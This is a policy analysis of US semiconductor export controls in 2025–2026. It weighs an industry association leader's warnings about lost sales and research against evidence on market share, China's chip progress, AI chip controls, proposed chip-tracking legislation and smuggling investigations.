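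The forecasts assume that the world market stays at its 2018 size, so the share of sales is the fairest comparison. Varas and Varadarajan's smaller forecast loss was eight points, but the share rose by about five, to its highest level since 1984. By 2025 the controls also went well beyond those they had assumed for that forecast.

Two of the study's assumptions were too pessimistic. Commerce granted licences, so sales to listed companies didn't stop completely, and other Chinese customers stayed with American suppliers more than it expected. According to ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, American companies still had 50.7% of the Chinese market in 2024, about the same share SIA had reported for 2017.

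None of this shows what would have happened without controls. Demand for AI chips, most of which American companies design, has raised the US share of sales and could be offsetting a loss from the controls. But if controls lowered that share by eight points in 2025, it would otherwise have been about 61%. That means another $64 billion in sales, more than four-fifths of what American companies sold in China in 2024. Chinese demand for AI chips has grown so much that a loss of that size isn't impossible, but nobody has demonstrated one.

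Research spending is harder to reconcile with Neuffer's warning. Companies still spend about 18% of their revenue on research, so it followed sales, as he said it would, but sales rose. In April 2026 SIA was still telling the US Trade Representative that sales abroad pay for research, and it now cited the 53.4% share as something trade policy should protect, according to Opportimes' *Top 5 Facts About the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2026).

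ITIF's 2025 model is a more cautious version of the same forecast. It estimates that American companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year if they lost the whole Chinese market. ITIF multiplied this by 17.7%, the share of revenue they spent on research in 2024, and got a research cut of about $14 billion. After five years, their share of sales would be about 38%, rather than the 48% expected if trade continued. ITIF makes clear that a complete break is hypothetical. In its mildest case, where controls cover only listed Chinese companies, research spending falls by about $1 billion. Actual research spending rose by roughly $20 billion between 2024 and 2025. The model also assumes that research spending falls in proportion to sales, so its results can't be evidence that this happens.

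Better evidence comes from companies directly affected by export controls. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers in several industries whose Chinese customers came under controls, in *Securing Technological Leadership?* for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as the government intended, but had trouble finding new ones at home or in friendly countries. Their combined market value fell by $130 billion. Bank lending to them, their profits and their employment also fell, according to CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*.

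That supports the first part of Neuffer's argument. There is less evidence for the next part, that lost sales lead to weaker technology. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the recent chip controls had no impact on American companies' innovation. The two findings are compatible, because a company can lose customers and market value while protecting its research budget. The AI boom has made that unusually easy, and companies may not be able to do it forever.

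Companies themselves report more harm. Seth reports in *US firms pay price for Trump’s China tariffs, export controls, study finds* that nearly half of the 175 companies that answered a 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council said export controls and sanctions had affected them. The council's members do business in China, so they have an interest in fewer restrictions. Being affected can also mean anything from extra paperwork to losing a major customer.

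### Did the controls speed up China's chipmakers?

If controls push China to build its own industry faster, the United States loses the sales and eventually its lead. SIA's 2018 testimony traced China's programme to a plan Beijing published in 2014, so the controls can't have started it. But they may have given Chinese buyers a reason to cooperate. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese companies are switching to local suppliers partly to guard against future controls, and partly because of government pressure and because Chinese chips are improving.

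The change is clearest in mature chips, the older types that go into cars, appliances and factory equipment. China now has about half the world's capacity for them. McGuire cites a projection that its share of production will rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027. The controls restrict these chips least, so subsidies and access to foreign machines probably explain more of the growth than the controls do.

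Chinese companies' sales have grown much less than their fabs. By ITIF's figures, they sold $28 billion of chips in 2024, and Chinese demand was $151 billion. Even if they had sold every chip at home, they would have met only 19% of that demand. Varas and Varadarajan put that share at 14% for 2018 and expected it to reach at least 25% by 2025. Beijing's target was 70%. Sales figures can miss chips that a company such as Huawei designs for its own products, but those chips are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

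The controls seem to have held China back in advanced chips. Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. In late 2025 China still could not produce chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale, according to McGuire, and it was three generations behind the leaders, up from two in 2019. The main obstacle is its lack of a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only ASML makes the machine, and the Dutch government has kept it out of China since 2019 at the US government's request.

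The gap is also wide in AI chips. McGuire estimated that America's best had five times the processing power of China's best, and would have 25 times as much by the end of 2027. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Both forecasts rely on the companies' published plans and are rough, as the difference between them shows, but in both China falls further behind.

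Chinese companies are nevertheless winning customers. The research firm TrendForce projects that they will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS. This figure is little evidence of quality, because a Chinese chip doesn't have to match Nvidia's to win a sale that Nvidia isn't allowed to make. But Huawei and others can now spend the money from these sales on research, just as Neuffer described American companies doing. He was probably right that controls would help Chinese suppliers find buyers, even though their best products are still far behind.

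His argument also works much better for some chips than others. Varas and Varadarajan found that China could turn to established non-American suppliers for 73% of its chip demand in 2018. It had no such suppliers for the other 27%, which included the most advanced processors. Banning sales of chips that China can buy elsewhere mostly hands those sales to competitors. A ban on the rest also costs American companies money, but it denies China chips it can't readily replace.

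Nobody has yet tested a complete set of controls on chipmaking machines. In October 2025 a House investigation found that differences between American and allied rules had let Chinese companies legally buy nearly $40 billion of advanced machines, according to PYMNTS's *US Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over China’s Access to Advanced Chip Tools* (2025). China bought 90 of ASML's second-best type of lithography machine in 2024, up from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022, and accounted for 70% of the company's sales of that type. Chinese fabs need those machines to make 7-nanometre chips, so part of China's progress under the controls has come from equipment that the controls didn't cover.

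## Controls on AI chips and the claim to AI leadership

Neuffer and the supporters of export controls agreed that the country with the most and best chips will probably lead in AI. Developers train large AI models on thousands of processors at once, and American companies design the best ones. Neuffer concluded that the United States should get as much of the world as possible to build on American chips, while supporters of the controls wanted to keep those chips away from China.

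These positions conflict less than they seem to. Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, wants tight controls on China but also wants American companies to "export confidently to allies and trusted partners". The dispute is mainly about China and how much inconvenience everyone else should accept to keep chips from ending up there.

### Two ideas of leadership

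In March 2025 the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. In its reply, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) called chips the "computing backbone" of AI. OpenAI had used about 10,000 AI chips to train the version of ChatGPT it launched in late 2022, and companies were now building clusters of 100,000 or more. SIA accepted that export controls were "important and necessary tools", but argued that American security also depended on the rest of the world adopting American technology. It asked for transparent licensing, more time to comply with new rules and a review of whether earlier controls had worked.

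SIA also complained that chips had become the "primary – if not singular" target of efforts to restrict AI. It cited an example of another company proposing hardware controls, the recommendations that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had sent the White House eight days earlier. Anthropic uses chips but doesn't sell them, so controls on China do it little harm and hold back some of its competitors.

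SIA pointed out that companies can rent time on AI chips over the internet, and that chipmakers can't control this. But that isn't a reason to loosen controls on the chips, because a government could also restrict the rentals.

In the main text of its submission, SIA worries about lost markets, unreliable supply and weaker national security, but doesn't discuss dangers from AI systems themselves, such as misuse or loss of human control. Feith touched on these dangers in his Senate testimony. He called Anthropic's Mythos model a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyberattacks, and he expected similar moments in biology. But he used this as a reason to keep such abilities from China, and he supported light regulation at home.

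Feith's main argument was that selling China more chips would relieve its worst shortage. In his view, China had good engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend money, and the one important ingredient it lacked was computing power. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei would make only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He added that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint.

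Suppose Alibaba trains a good model on Nvidia chips and sells access to it in Indonesia. This is a success by Neuffer's measure, because the model runs on American hardware, but a failure by Feith's, because a Chinese company has won business that an American cloud or AI company could have had. Feith's measure seems better for judging leadership in AI as a whole, since it includes models and cloud services as well as chips.

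His conclusion also depends on controls keeping compute from China, which they have done only in part. He cited an independent estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely and estimates the share at almost half. Neuffer could cite these figures as evidence that controls don't work very well, but they are also the best argument for stricter enforcement, which he mostly opposed.

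### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule extended export licensing requirements for AI chips to most of the world. Close allies could buy fairly freely, China and other adversaries remained cut off, and other countries faced limits on how many chips they could import.

In the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), Neuffer said he was "deeply disappointed" that officials had rushed out such a large change "without any meaningful input from industry". He warned that the rule would cede strategic markets to competitors. His complaint about process is fair, at least on timing. The administration also used an interim final rule, which an agency can issue before hearing public comments.

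The rule was worldwide because chips can reach Chinese companies through other countries. Later events support that concern. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, for reasons Feith considers partly good, but did not formally replace it. Since 2022, American controls had covered Chinese companies both in China and abroad, and the Biden administration had folded those restrictions into the new rule. Once enforcement stopped, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than any the United States allows into China. BIS did not state publicly that such sales needed a licence until 31 May 2026.

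Neuffer had asked for a better rule, so he isn't responsible for the gap the administration left when it dropped this one. But the gap shows that the rule, which he described only as a threat to exports, was also useful. His prediction about lost markets remains untested because the administration dropped the rule before customers had much time to react.

### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 supporters of the GAIN AI Act tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On 5 September Neuffer (2025) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress, asking them to leave it out. The bill would have required a company seeking an export licence for advanced chips to certify that no American buyer wanted them and that the sale would not disrupt American supply. Without that certification, officials would presume they should refuse the licence.

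Neuffer argued that no company could honestly sign such a certificate. Chip companies make many of these chips to order, and production takes months. An American cloud company might order chips in January for delivery in July, and a foreign customer might ask for the same chips in March. If the American order counts as a backlog, the seller can't export, and the next American order would block exports again. Neuffer added that any American could hold up a sale indefinitely by signalling an interest in buying.

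He had other complaints about the bill:

- It covered chips that currently need no licence, such as those in games consoles, and extended restrictions to more than 140 new countries.
- Companies would have to publish confidential information about prices and customers, which could create antitrust problems.
- It would write performance thresholds into law that were already out of date.

This is the strongest of Neuffer's objections to the three measures, but much of it concerns how the bill was drafted. He also wrote that the bill wasn't needed to ensure an adequate US chip supply. If he was right, a narrower bill that blocked an export only when it delayed an existing American order would have cost the industry little, but he didn't suggest one.

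The sponsors wanted Americans to get chips first when supplies are scarce. Nvidia now says it agrees. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that America "should always have access to the most advanced chips first" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who had championed the GAIN AI Act, was unimpressed, and said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

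Congress left the measure out of the 2025 defence bill, as Neuffer had asked. His letter probably wasn't decisive. If Banks's figure is right, Nvidia spent more than twice SIA's annual lobbying budget on this one bill, and it had the White House on its side.

### Licensed sales to China

The administration repeatedly changed which chips Nvidia could sell to China. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it also agreed to exports of the much more capable H200. The Commerce Department then attached fairly restrictive licensing rules, and by April 2026 China had not received any H200s.

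Feith thought Beijing might be as responsible for this as Washington. Some Chinese officials may want their AI companies to rely on Huawei, while others may be holding out for Blackwells. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, although it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

Neuffer did not mention either chip in his September 2025 letter or his March 2026 statement on the Chip Security Act. Licensed sales fit his general argument about revenue from China, but SIA's members had very unequal stakes in them, which may explain why he stuck to general principles. The H200 also complicates his argument, because its sales did not return after Washington permitted them.

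### The Chip Security Act

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the chip-tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The sponsors shared Neuffer's premise, and a July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) begins with the statement that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide.

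Neuffer publicly opposed the Chip Security Act on 3 March 2026. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), he said SIA could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also argued that rushed security features could undermine foreign customers' trust in American chips. He offered to work with Congress on other ways to stop smuggling but didn't name any.

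A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a random number and timing how long the chip takes to sign the number with a secret key and return it. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes a similar plan by Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, to verify chips with cryptographic challenges.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer unless someone has copied its key.

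The method works less well near borders, such as in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from China. A smuggler could also try to extract the key and have another machine use it to respond from Malaysia, or could disconnect the chip. A missing response would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show where the chip had gone. Neuffer's word "untested" is fair if it means that nobody has run such a system worldwide against determined smugglers.

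The description "potentially infeasible" is harder to defend. Foster said that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts told Reuters that it was readily available. Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says there are working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". It also objects that trade associations want proof at "global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, which nobody can provide without deploying the technology.

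In November 2026, MIT Technology Review reported Foster's account that Nvidia had privately assured him it could implement technical safeguards. According to Newsroom America, he said the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that it never put this in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to comment on his account or confirm it.

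This is the recollection of one politician who wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's actions are better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the location of their products. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It may be easier to evade than a mechanism inside the chip, but it makes a blanket claim of infeasibility hard to believe.

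Neuffer's objection also covered only part of what the bill allows. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that the bill doesn't mandate a specific technology and that companies could use periodic on-site audits instead. The version lawmakers were preparing to pass in December would accept inventory monitoring in place of tracking.

His point about trust is better. A foreign government may hesitate to build its AI industry on chips that Washington can track, especially if Washington could also switch them off. Foster's original plan would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. The sponsors appear to have taken this concern seriously. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, their draft avoided mandatory kill switches, banned features that weaken cybersecurity and left more invasive measures for later study. Some buyers may still dislike the tracking, but China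 is the main alternative supplier, and its chips are much weaker and scarcer.

Tracking can't solve the problem SIA raised in 2025, because a chip in Malaysia that Alibaba rents over the internet would pass every location check.

### After Neuffer left

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented advanced chips to Chinese companies. American officials have investigated whether it smuggled chips into China. Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of diversion.

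According to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access that month, the first policy response to the scandal. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by renting chips in data centres in other countries. BIS is therefore addressing remote use at least partly by restricting chip exports, the approach SIA had complained about.

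The rule creates the kind of burden Neuffer used to warn about. An executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Nvidia, though, said it would apply the rule's requirements worldwide and asked Congress to give the rule a firmer legal basis. It also said Congress should work with the administration to decide which chips companies can sell to countries of concern, and how many.

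This did little to calm Congress. House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, although he had previously insisted there was no evidence of smuggling. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, questioned his credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

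Lawmakers had been trying since at least July to add three export control bills to the 2026 defence bill, a move that Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. By December the bills would do the following:

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, addresses remote access and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
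| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, and gives allies 150 days to align their controls |

House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the annual defence bill when Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling his support a significant endorsement. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to include them. None of the three was law by 5 December, but congressional leaders expected to release the text of the defence bill within days, and Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.
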